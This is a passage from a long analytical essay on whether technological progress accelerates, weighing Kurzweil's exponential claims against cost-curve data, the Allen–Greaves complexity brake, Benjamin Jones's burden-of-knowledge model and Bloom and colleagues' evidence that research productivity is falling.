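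| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| Japanese beer | 3% | 23 years |
| US milk | 2% | 35 years |

Thirteen of the 66 showed no statistically significant improvement. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled.

Only five of the 66 technologies got cheaper by more than 12 percent a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes. Kurzweil charts at least three of them. His curves accurately show the fast end of the distribution but provide little information about the other 61.

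Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each was improving. Performance measurements existed for only 30 technologies, so they used those to work out how the rate of improvement depends on the centrality of a technology's patents, then applied the result to the rest. Centrality measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that link other patents.

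The estimated rates average 19 percent a year and range from 1.9 percent, for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages computer networks. More than 60 percent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and candles, hammocks and coat hangers are among the slowest. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5 percent a year. The fastest twenty all involve software.

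The top of this range is much less certain than the middle. Before a small correction, the formula gives a technology with an average centrality of 0.5 a rate of about 15 percent, and one with 0.8 a rate of about 100 percent. Raising centrality by 0.05 raises the estimated rate by more than a third. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports measured rates of 3 to 65 percent a year, so an estimate of 228.8 percent is far outside the data that could have been used to fit the formula. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over long periods.

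### Whether the rates rise

An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate, so whether it counts as acceleration depends on how one measures pace. If a technology improves by 7 percent a year, its absolute annual gain roughly doubles in a decade, which fits Kurzweil's ten-year doubling, but its percentage rate stays the same. With his double exponential, Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

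Farmer and Lafond's results mostly support constant rates. They model each technology's cost as

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

where μ is a fixed yearly change that differs between technologies. To test the model, they pretended to stand at a past date, estimated μ from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts. The errors grew with time much as the model predicts, once they allowed for shocks in neighboring years to resemble each other. Some technologies did change trend abruptly, but not often enough to ruin the forecasts. Singh and colleagues also treat each technology's rate as constant to a good approximation.

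Computing is the main exception to steady rates of improvement. Kurzweil's doubling times of three years, then two, then one correspond to growth of 26, 41 and 100 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond note that other long-run studies of computing also found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. Most of their series are too short to reveal a slow rise. Still, their evidence for steady rates covers dozens of technologies, while the historical evidence for a rising rate comes mostly from computing.

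Artificial intelligence may be a second case. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found exponential growth at roughly constant rates in AI patents, publications and test scores. It was published in January 2025, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were only months old. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures had sped up relative to a single trend fitted from 2023 onward. Two separate trends predicted those three measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. This single step up to a faster rate after a change of method resembles Kurzweil's succession of approaches in computing, but it doesn't yet show a rate that keeps rising.

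### Events that add and events that multiply

Steady exponential improvement seems hard to square with a falling number of innovations per person. The two fit together easily if each innovation improves capability by a percentage. Let n be the number of events per year, t the number of years and A₀ the starting level of capability. If each event adds a fixed amount a, then

capability = A₀ + a × n × t

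If each event raises capability by a fixed fraction b, then

capability = A₀ × (1 + b)^(n × t)

A constant number of events per year makes capability grow linearly in the additive model and exponentially in the percentage model. In the percentage model, 40 events a year that each raise capability by 0.05 percent produce growth of 2 percent a year, which doubles capability in about 35 years. The table uses an invented population, and its additive column adds 0.05 percent of the starting level for each event.

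| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year | Events per billion people | Capability, additive | Capability, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 6 | 40 | 6.7 | 170 | 201 |
| 70 | 8 | 40 | 5 | 240 | 405 |
| 105 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 310 | 816 |

Events per person fall by 60 percent over the century, while capability in the last column grows eightfold without approaching a limit. Like Kremer's model, this contradicts Huebner's premise about unlimited technology, but for a different reason. In the percentage model, a wider base of existing technology makes each event add more capability but doesn't make events more frequent, so a plot of event frequency can't show the effect. Huebner's "level of technology" is a running total of events, so each event adds the same amount no matter how much technology already exists.

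The percentage model doesn't predict accelerating growth if the total count of innovations really falls. If each event raises capability by 0.05 percent, Huebner's fitted curve implies growth of 2.1 percent a year in 1980 but only 1.2 percent in 2024. The curve leaves about 1,320 events after 2004, which together would raise capability by 93 percent, slightly less than a doubling. In 2004 the world would have been 52 percent of the way to its final capability, compared with the 85 percent he gets by counting events.

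The 0.05 percent figure is only an illustration, and real events differ enormously in size. The evidence that improvement works by percentages comes from performance curves. Singh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, which found that performance improves exponentially even in technologies whose yearly patent counts don't grow exponentially. Under the additive model, their performance would follow something closer to a straight line.

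But another explanation of steady curves makes them depend on growth elsewhere. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B and w are constants for each technology. In Nagy and colleagues' tests, this rule predicted costs slightly better than a plain exponential in time. The difference was small, they found, because production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

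Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20 percent. If output grows so that the cumulative total doubles every ten years, cost falls by a steady 2.2 percent a year. If yearly output then stops growing, the next doubling takes about 14 years, the one after that 29, and the third 58. On Wright's account, cost keeps falling after the market stops expanding, but more and more slowly. Growing research effort could sustain a steady rate of improvement in a similar way. We can't tell from the records whether time or production matters more, because they include few technologies whose output fell.

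### Which curves get drawn

That gap in the records is a selection effect. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data were available for technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production records, and people keep such records for products that sell. Farmer and Lafond also chose data by availability, then dropped the 13 technologies without significant improvement because they wanted to forecast improving technologies. This was sensible for their purpose, but their finding that improving technologies improve exponentially doesn't show how common improvement is.

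Other samples contain more stalls. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) describes eleven series, with 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years and 18 plateaus averaging 21. The longest bridge span did not increase for 45 years after 1937. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years. The group identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and looked mostly at records for size, speed or power, which don't reflect cheaper production. It suggests physical limits as one cause and weaker incentives as another, such as when cheap fuel makes efficient tractors less attractive.

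The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi told Adler that exponential growth is very uncommon in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter". Exponential growth is more common in the cost data than he claimed, at least over a few decades. Air speed is a fair example of growth that ended the way he described.

The choice of measure can mislead as much as the choice of technology. Some commenters on the review of Kurzweil's book objected that his case for solar power relied on total installed capacity, not on power per dollar. Installed capacity can grow exponentially from almost nothing even if the technology doesn't improve. The cost of panels did fall by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, but they add that the cost of the rest of a solar installation has fallen more slowly.

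Even accurate performance curves don't give a single overall rate of progress. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, notes that the link between processing power and economic value is far from linear. If two technologies start at 100, and one improves by 2 percent a year and the other by 40 percent, their average grows by 21 percent in the first year and by 38 percent in the eleventh. Progress appears to accelerate although neither rate has changed.

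Suppose a task costs $100, half for computing and half for labor, and the price of computing halves every year while wages stay the same. The total cost falls by 25 percent in the first year, 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, and it never drops below $50. Measured by total cost, progress appears to slow, although computing keeps improving at the same rate.

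## The complexity brake and the growing burden of knowledge

Cheaper computing speeds up only the parts of a task that computers do. In their October 2011 Technology Review essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves similarly argued that even if computers kept getting faster, a Singularity would also need much smarter software.

### The argument as premises

AI Impacts broke the essay into premises, and two web pages quote it at length: *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin, and the online notes *Existential risk from AI*. The argument goes roughly like this:

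1. A Singularity needs smarter software as well as faster hardware. Running today's software at higher speed isn't enough.
2. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by copying a brain, or by designing something equivalent from scratch.
3. Each route requires a deep understanding of cognition, which scientists have only begun to acquire.
4. Such understanding comes irregularly, and each deeper level demands more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. This is the complexity brake.
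5. Getting there by about 2045, Kurzweil's date, would take a massive acceleration in brain science, which the brake makes unlikely.

Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain wouldn't avoid the third premise, because making a working copy would still require understanding how the brain works. They gave the example of a bird. Even with a complete anatomical drawing, nobody could simulate its flight without also knowing how its parts work together.

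The fourth premise claims that discoveries arrive unpredictably, as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself) did, and that a complexity brake slows progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted a passage supporting the second claim, in which Allen and Greaves write that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons. Irregular progress can still be fast on average, so the case for a slowdown depends on the brake alone.

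The complexity brake is a general claim about science, while the forecast that there will be no Singularity by 2045 concerns one technology. Only the third premise, that building highly capable AI requires a deep theory of cognition, connects them. If that premise is false, brain science could slow down as Allen and Greaves expected and the forecast could still be wrong.

AI Impacts also objected that the essay's claims are too qualitative to support a date. A science can slow down every year and still reach a particular result by 2045, if the result is close enough. To rule that out, Allen and Greaves needed to estimate how much progress the result requires and how fast the science will advance.

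The neurologist Steven Novella illustrated a similar idea with numbers a year earlier, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He suggested that for some problems, each 1 percent improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If research tools doubled in power every year, they would become ten times as powerful every 3.3 years, and researchers would gain one percentage point in that time. Exponentially better tools would therefore produce only steady progress. Novella contrasted this with decoding the human genome, where the last tenth was no harder than the first, so better tools kept speeding up the work.

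### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on October 19. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like his "will work until they don't", and he answered that they were confusing one method with the succession of methods behind the long-term trend. As vacuum tubes neared their limit, for example, the pressure to find a replacement grew. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, which can predict the behavior of a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He thinks the overall trend is similarly predictable even though individual research projects are not.

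The gas comparison addresses the irregularity of discovery but not the complexity brake, because an average can be predictable and still be falling. The vacuum tube example comes closer to addressing the brake, but it depends on the assumption that pressure to find a replacement is enough to produce one. If each replacement takes more research to find than the last, research effort must also keep growing.

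Kurzweil's main answer to the brake is that the brain's design is repetitive, so its complexity can't keep unfolding forever. He starts from the genome, which has about 3.2 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 800 million bytes. Much of it repeats, and he estimated in 2010 that compression without loss would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. (His estimates vary. He gave 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and his 2005 book has 30 to 100 million, according to *Responses to contrarianism in AI*.)

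The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Identifying each one's target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes, so a full list would fill roughly 460 trillion bytes, about nine million times the size of the compressed genome. Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every circuit is unique. He concludes that this can't be true and that the genome must describe a few patterns that the brain repeats many times. In the cerebellum, which helps control movement, he counts a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and he puts the number of pattern-recognition modules in the cortex at about a billion.

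Researchers could therefore learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, without studying every circuit, and then use what they found to design AI. Kurzweil did not propose to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He accepted that much of the brain's information comes from experience, but added that AI systems can learn from experience too.

### What the genome does and doesn't limit

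Kurzweil had already used the genome argument in 2010, and the biologist PZ Myers had objected that the proteins that build a brain interact in complex ways that the genome doesn't specify. Novella largely agreed with Myers and added that the brain's development also depends on use and experience. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, binocular vision needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. He thought it made no sense to speak of a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, as Kurzweil had.

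Novella also doubted that the modules are simple copies. Each one has its own pattern of connections to other regions and to the body, and those patterns may carry much of the information, though nobody knows how a pattern of connections stores a word. He thought the repetition was most convincing in the primary visual cortex, where the neurons form a grid that matches the field of view. He wrote that researchers have made the most progress there because it is the easiest case.

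Even if Kurzweil's byte count is right, a short genome can still produce a brain that is hard to understand. A program of a few lines can print the digits of pi indefinitely, but someone who saw only a long stretch of digits from the middle would struggle to work out the program. In the Edge essay, Kurzweil himself describes the genome as specifying processes that start from randomness and then organize themselves. To explain a brain, scientists have to find out what those processes do, and a short genome may not make that quick.

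The genome argument succeeds against one strong version of the brake, which holds that each of the brain's circuits needs its own theory. But it doesn't show how many levels of explanation lie between a gene and a thought, which is what Allen and Greaves asked.

### Jones's model of the burden

Allen and Greaves asserted that specialization slows science but gave no mechanism. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose equation Kremer used) had already proposed one in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2009). He started from the fact that nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered. People can inherit a factory, but they have to learn physics themselves. Newton said he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that one first has to climb up their backs,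 which takes longer as the giants grow.

His model treats knowledge as a circle, with subjects such as electronics and biochemistry at different points. Each innovator masters an arc of the circle. Three equations describe the choice:

depth of knowledge: D = X^δ

cost of education = (b × D)^ε

innovator's output = X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

X is the economy's productivity, used as a measure of its level of technology, and L is the number of people in the same specialty. The last column gives invented example values.

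| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Breadth of expertise, from 0 to 1 (the whole circle) | |
| δ | How fast the depth of knowledge grows as technology advances | 2 |
| ε | How steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned | 1 |
| χ | How much existing technology helps innovators (negative if it has used up the easy ideas) | 0.5 |
| σ | How much innovators in a crowded specialty duplicate one another's work | 0.25 |
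| β | How much broad expertise helps | 0.5 |

In Jones's model, people choose between research and ordinary work, and enough of them choose research that both pay the same over a lifetime. Jones shows that innovators then spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so as incomes rise, each generation learns more than the last, even if the frontier of knowledge hasn't moved.

When δ is greater than 1/ε, knowledge deepens faster than innovators increase their learning, so each of them masters a narrower arc of knowledge. In the example, the amount each innovator learns grows as fast as the economy's productivity, but the depth of knowledge grows twice as fast, so expertise narrows. Innovators with narrower expertise have fewer ideas of their own and need teammates to carry them out.

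In the long run, productivity grows at the rate

g = (1 − σ) × n / [1 − χ + β × (δ − 1/ε)]

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent a year, the top line is 0.75 percent and the bottom line is 1, so productivity grows by 0.75 percent a year. Each generation's breadth shrinks at the same rate and halves in about 92 years. If δ were 1, knowledge would deepen only as fast as people learned more, the bottom line would be 0.5, and growth would be 1.5 percent. The burden halves growth in this case.

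Jones's model extends the research equation that Kremer used, in which φ measures how strongly existing technology helps people invent more. In the model, φ equals χ − β × (δ − 1/ε). In the example, the burden of knowledge lowers φ from 0.5 to 0. Kurzweil's exponential growth requires φ to be exactly 1, so existing technology would have to become useful fast enough to make up for the whole burden of learning it.

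### Jones's tests

Jones tested the model on US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million patents granted from 1975 on, the records name the inventors, so he could follow individual people. The patent office doesn't record birth dates, so he took them from a public website, which gave a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose zip codes he had.

| Measure | Who it covers | Trend |
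|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Inventors who first appear after 1985, aged 25 to 35 | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Inventors per patent | All patents, 1975 to 1999 | From 1.70 to 2.25, up 32% |
| Chance of switching field between patents | Solo inventors with two applications within three years, 1975 to 1993 | Down about 6% per decade |
| Time between an inventor's patents | Inventors with two applications within three years, 1975 to 1993 | No clear trend |

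Jones uses age at first patent as a proxy for the length of education, and a falling chance of switching fields as a proxy for growing specialization. Teams grew in all 36 technology categories he examined. (His revised figures, in a 2008 manuscript, are 1.73 and 2.33 inventors per patent.) The chance of switching fields fell in 34 categories, though the fall was statistically significant in only 20. Age at first patent rose in 29.

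The age result rests on the weakest data. Patents list a zip code only when the inventor hasn't assigned the rights to a company or university, so the sample leans towards people who worked independently at some point, and it covers only 7.5 percent of US inventors. Jones found that the other trends in this group were similar to those in the full data. The age result also fits evidence that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their major work rose by six years over the twentieth century.

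Jones also compared fields. In the model, people avoid fields that demand extra training without extra pay, so inventors in deeper fields start no later than others, but they specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams. He measured depth by the number of earlier patents in the chain of citations behind each patent. Inventors' average age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of the 36 categories, while average team size ranged from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Among patents with very long citation chains, a rise of one standard deviation in depth went with about one more inventor per patent.

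The similar ages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the average age of people between 25 and 35 can't be far from 30. The differences in team size don't have this problem.

Each trend has other possible causes. Cheaper travel and communication could enlarge teams, and companies may have become more generous about listing contributors. Jones's stronger argument considers the trends together. If the frontier of knowledge hadn't moved further away, more specialized inventors should have needed less education, but they seem to have had more.

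He also uses teams to explain why patents per American research worker fell by about 50 percent after 1975, calling the rise in team size "roughly consistent in magnitude" with this fall. But if each inventor's name appears on patents as often as before, going from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent lowers patents per inventor by only 24 percent. His US trend of 17 percent growth in team size per decade gives a fall of about 30 percent. Bigger teams therefore account for a good part of the fall, but something else must explain the rest, such as a shift towards research that doesn't lead to patents.

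Huebner, who pictures people filling in the twigs and leaves of a tree, offers a different explanation, that the best ideas have already been found. Jones concedes that output figures alone can't distinguish this from the burden of knowledge, because either could make each researcher less productive. His evidence on careers supports the burden of knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that good ideas are also running short.

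### What happened to the forecast

Allen and Greaves wrote that people couldn't create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. AI developers have since made a lot of progress without one. To make a language model, they write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers in a network of simple units until the network predicts text well. They don't need a theory of how people think, and researchers still understand only part of how the finished models work.

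In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By 2026, language models were writing much of the software at the companies that build them. Epoch AI's finding that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023 also counts against the essay's expectation that AI research would not improve fast.

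Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected on October 13 that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of scanning technology, but AI advanced by other means. Kurzweil noted in his reply to Allen that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain, but he still expected brain research to supply the methods that would speed it up. Language models get their ability mostly from enormous amounts of text and computing. Kurzweil's genome argument fits them well in one respect, because a short training program plus a great deal of experience produces something far more complicated than the program.

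Speech recognition followed the same pattern. Novella used it in 2010 as his example of a technology with diminishing returns, but within a few years neural networks had cut its error rates sharply. The brake he described did slow the older methods, but it didn't apply to neural networks.

All this refutes the third premise, at least for the abilities AI systems now have. Allen and Greaves's forecast that no Singularity will happen by 2045 could still be right, since that year is nineteen years away and no Singularity in Kurzweil's sense has happened. But anyone who still agrees with the forecast needs a different reason from the one they gave.

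In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement depend on growth assumptions with too little support. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, he objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that machine intelligence has doubled every 18 months along with hardware. Fifty years of such doublings multiply computing power about ten billion times, and Thorstad thinks intelligence has grown far less. If he is right, steady progress in AI has needed exponentially growing computing power. This is also a kind of brake, and it doesn't depend on anybody's need to understand the brain. Progress can still be fast as long as developers keep increasing the computing power they use.

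The general claim about science also still holds. Better language models don't show that neuroscientists have begun to understand the brain faster, and Jones's evidence comes from inventors in every field, most of whom worked outside AI. Whether machines can take on the burden of knowledge for people is a separate question, since a copy of a trained model doesn't need to be trained again.

### Rising difficulty without a ceiling

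Jones's mechanism resembles one of Huebner's explanations, the limit of the human brain, because people learn at a limited speed and have limited time. But Huebner turned his limit into a fixed total number of innovations, while Jones's model sets no total.

Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and each year's increase in technology is proportional to X^φ, with φ below 1. Starting from almost nothing, technology then grows in proportion to

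t^(1 / (1 − φ))

where t is the number of years since the start. The table shows how long it takes technology to double again after the first 100 years.

| φ | Growth of technology | Next doubling (years) | Doubling after that (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | in proportion to t² | 41 | 59 |
| 0 | in proportion to t | 100 | 200 |
| −1 | in proportion to √t | 300 | 1,200 |

Technology keeps growing in every row, though people living through a 1,200-year wait may see little difference from a ceiling. Even so, more researchers or better education would bring more innovation indefinitely if innovations only become harder to find, whereas they would just use up the remainder sooner if the total is fixed.

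The two also predict different kinds of decline. On Huebner's bell curve, the innovation rate falls by a larger percentage each year. In Jones's case, the percentage decline in technology's growth rate shrinks over time, to about 1 percent a year after a century and half a percent after two. Telling them apart would take a long series of measurements unaffected by changes in compilers' standards.

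Jones says the burden could ease if existing knowledge became more useful, which would raise χ, or if a scientific revolution replaced a mass of old theory with something simpler, so that newcomers had less to learn. Better teaching would also help, though he suspects that the speed of learning has physiological limits.

A true ceiling could still arise if training came to fill an entire working life. If the starting age kept rising at the pace Jones measured, 0.66 years per decade, a career that now runs from age 30 to 65 would shrink to nothing in about 530 years. Long before then, inventors could specialize more narrowly and work with more people, as they already do.

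## Progress per researcher

If each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new, the average researcher should produce less progress than before, even if total progress holds up. The strongest modern evidence of such a decline comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares progress with research effort in the US economy as a whole and in chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. (This is Charles Jones, whose research equation Kremer used, not Benjamin Jones, who described the burden of knowledge.) In the final version, from 2020, Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

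### Growth divided by effective researchers

Their measure is

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For a chip or a crop, the growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in what it can do. For a whole economy, it is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with a university degree. It is the number of graduates the money could hire, even if some of it is spent on laboratory equipment. Dividing by earnings avoids the problem in Huebner's comparison with income, because rising salaries no longer look like extra effort. It also adjusts for differences in talent, since less able researchers usually earn less and so count for less.

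For this measure, Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises productivity by a constant percentage on average. A constant number of researchers can then sustain exponential growth as long as their research productivity stays constant. Most recent models of economic growth assume that it does, and Bloom and colleagues wanted to test this. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

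### The chip case

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of 41 percent a year, or 35 percent with continuous compounding, the rate Bloom and colleagues use. They treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM, they used the share of patents in semiconductors to estimate how much of the spending went on chips. After they divided by earnings, research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level. Setting effort in 1971 at 1 gives:

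- research productivity in 1971 = 35 / 1 = 35
- research productivity in 2014 = 35 / 18 = 1.9

Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold in 43 years, or about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. If it had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

This result is a problem for Kurzweil's double exponential as well as for the economists' models. Spending on chip research grew exponentially, as he assumes for computing, but the growth rate of transistor counts stayed constant. Moore's law is usually cited as an example of technology speeding up its own progress, yet sustaining it took more and more researchers. But the chip case doesn't directly refute Kurzweil's curve, because that curve measures computations per dollar, which also depends on chip speed,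 design and manufacturing cost.

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts. The fall is 8-fold with the narrowest industry-wide definition and 26-fold with the broadest. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's growth. Rival companies also duplicate one another's work, which would make total effort grow faster than useful effort. Bloom and colleagues point out that even halving the growth rate of effort, an adjustment they call extreme, still leaves a decline, of about 4-fold for chips.

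### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

The table shows a selection of their results from the 2017 version.

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 years |
| Chips | 1971 to 2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969 to 2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 years |
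| Corn, with crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | 11 years |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | rising |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | 20 years |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975 to 2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | 116 years |
| Breast cancer, by clinical trials | 1975 to 2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | 7 years |
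| Companies' sales | three decades from 1980 to 2015 | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | 6 years |

Most of the 41-fold economy-wide fall in research productivity comes from the growth in research effort. Slower productivity growth contributes a factor of less than two. The economy-wide figure could be misleading, because researchers may have spread out over a growing number of products. If the numbers of researchers and products both doubled, each product would have as many researchers as before, and research productivity within each could be constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying narrow cases such as corn.

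Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year on average. Research on better seeds grew much faster, so research productivity fell. The size of the decline depends heavily on whether one also counts research on pesticides and herbicides, which grew more slowly. On that broader definition, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year, so the claim in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is slightly too strong.

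Results vary most in medicine. Bloom and colleagues measured drug research by the number of new drugs US regulators approved each year, and found that research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided by the number of research publications or clinical trials. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. For all cancers together, productivity fell 4.8-fold from 1975 to 2006 when counting only trials, but 1.2-fold when counting all publications. Publications are also an odd measure of effort, because researchers can split the same work into more papers.

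The company data cover thousands of publicly traded US firms. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for ideas. This is the weakest evidence, since sales depend on demand and competition, and large companies usually grow by a smaller percentage. Still, research productivity measured by sales rose in only 12 percent of the 469 companies that could be followed for three decades. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a company's sales shrank. When they included those companies with a minimum growth rate of 1 percent, the average fall in research productivity was 8-fold instead of 9-fold.

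### Percentages or absolute steps

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that progress is getting harder by this measure, but questioned why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The alternative is to measure absolute gains, such as transistors added per chip or bushels added per acre.

For chips, measuring progress by transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the result. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, so a year's growth in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period, so the yearly gain per researcher rose about 165,000-fold.

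In the other cases, progress per researcher still falls when measured in absolute terms instead of percentages. If corn yields doubled between 1969 and 2009, the 52-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher becomes a 26-fold fall in bushels gained per researcher. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, so it almost tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. The economy's 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher then becomes a fall of about 14-fold in absolute gains per researcher.

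US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life and numbers of drugs rather than in percentage growth. The declines they found in medical progress per researcher don't depend on expecting exponential growth.

Percentages are a fair test of Kurzweil's law, because he says that technology grows exponentially or faster. They are less clearly suited to judging whether scientists have become less useful, because adding 1 percent to a very advanced technology may be a far greater achievement than adding 1 percent to a crude one.

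### Steady growth from a growing workforce

Bloom and colleagues explain the pattern with the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones and others developed in the 1990s. In an endogenous growth model, a country that permanently puts more people into research grows faster permanently. In a semi-endogenous model, the extra researchers speed up growth only for a while, and in the long run growth depends on how fast their number increases. The model uses the research equation that Kremer took from Jones, with β written for 1 − φ and output proportional to the number of researchers. With A for the level of technology and S for the number of researchers,

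growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, research productivity never falls. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves research productivity. For the growth rate to stay constant, the number of researchers has to grow just fast enough to cancel the falling term A^(−β), which gives

long-run growth of technology = growth of research effort / β

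Research effort in the US economy grew by 4.3 percent a year. With β estimated at 3.4, technology should have grown by about 1.3 percent a year, which is close to the actual 1.5 percent. This match isn't an independent test, because the estimate of β comes from the same data.

The value of β explains why the trend for chips reversed when measured in absolute steps. The yearly gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1 − β), so it rises as technology advances if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. Chips have a β of only 0.2, the mildest diminishing returns of any of the economists' main cases. Progress per researcher in chips fell quickly because the industry added researchers so quickly, not because chips are an unusually hard field.

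The model also gives an answer to what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. Starting from growth rate g₀, growth after t years would be

g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

| Case | β | φ | Growth now | Growth after 50 years with no added researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's basic model | 0 | 1 | any rate | unchanged |
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.8 | 35% | 8% |
| Kremer's estimate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2% | 1.3% |
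| US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Research can't take up a growing share of the workforce forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. The US population grew by about 1.2 percent a year between 1932 and 2007. If the number of researchers grew at that pace, a β of 3.4 implies that technology would grow by only about 0.35 percent a year. Much of the growth of the past century therefore came from a one-time shift of people and money into research.

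These findings, like Benjamin Jones's model, don't imply that technology has an economic limit. *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, the economists' summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports encouraging signs that new ideas haven't run out, though finding them costs more. Huebner's twigs and leaves would fit the rising cost, but nothing in the economists' data corresponds to his estimate that technology has reached 85 percent of its economic limit.

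### Patents per inventor

In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter looked for diminishing returns in US patent records, measured by patents per inventor, to test the common assumption that future innovation will be as productive as it has been in the recent past. A companion chapter, *Productivity of Invention* (Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky), concluded that the optimistic view "may be unwarranted".

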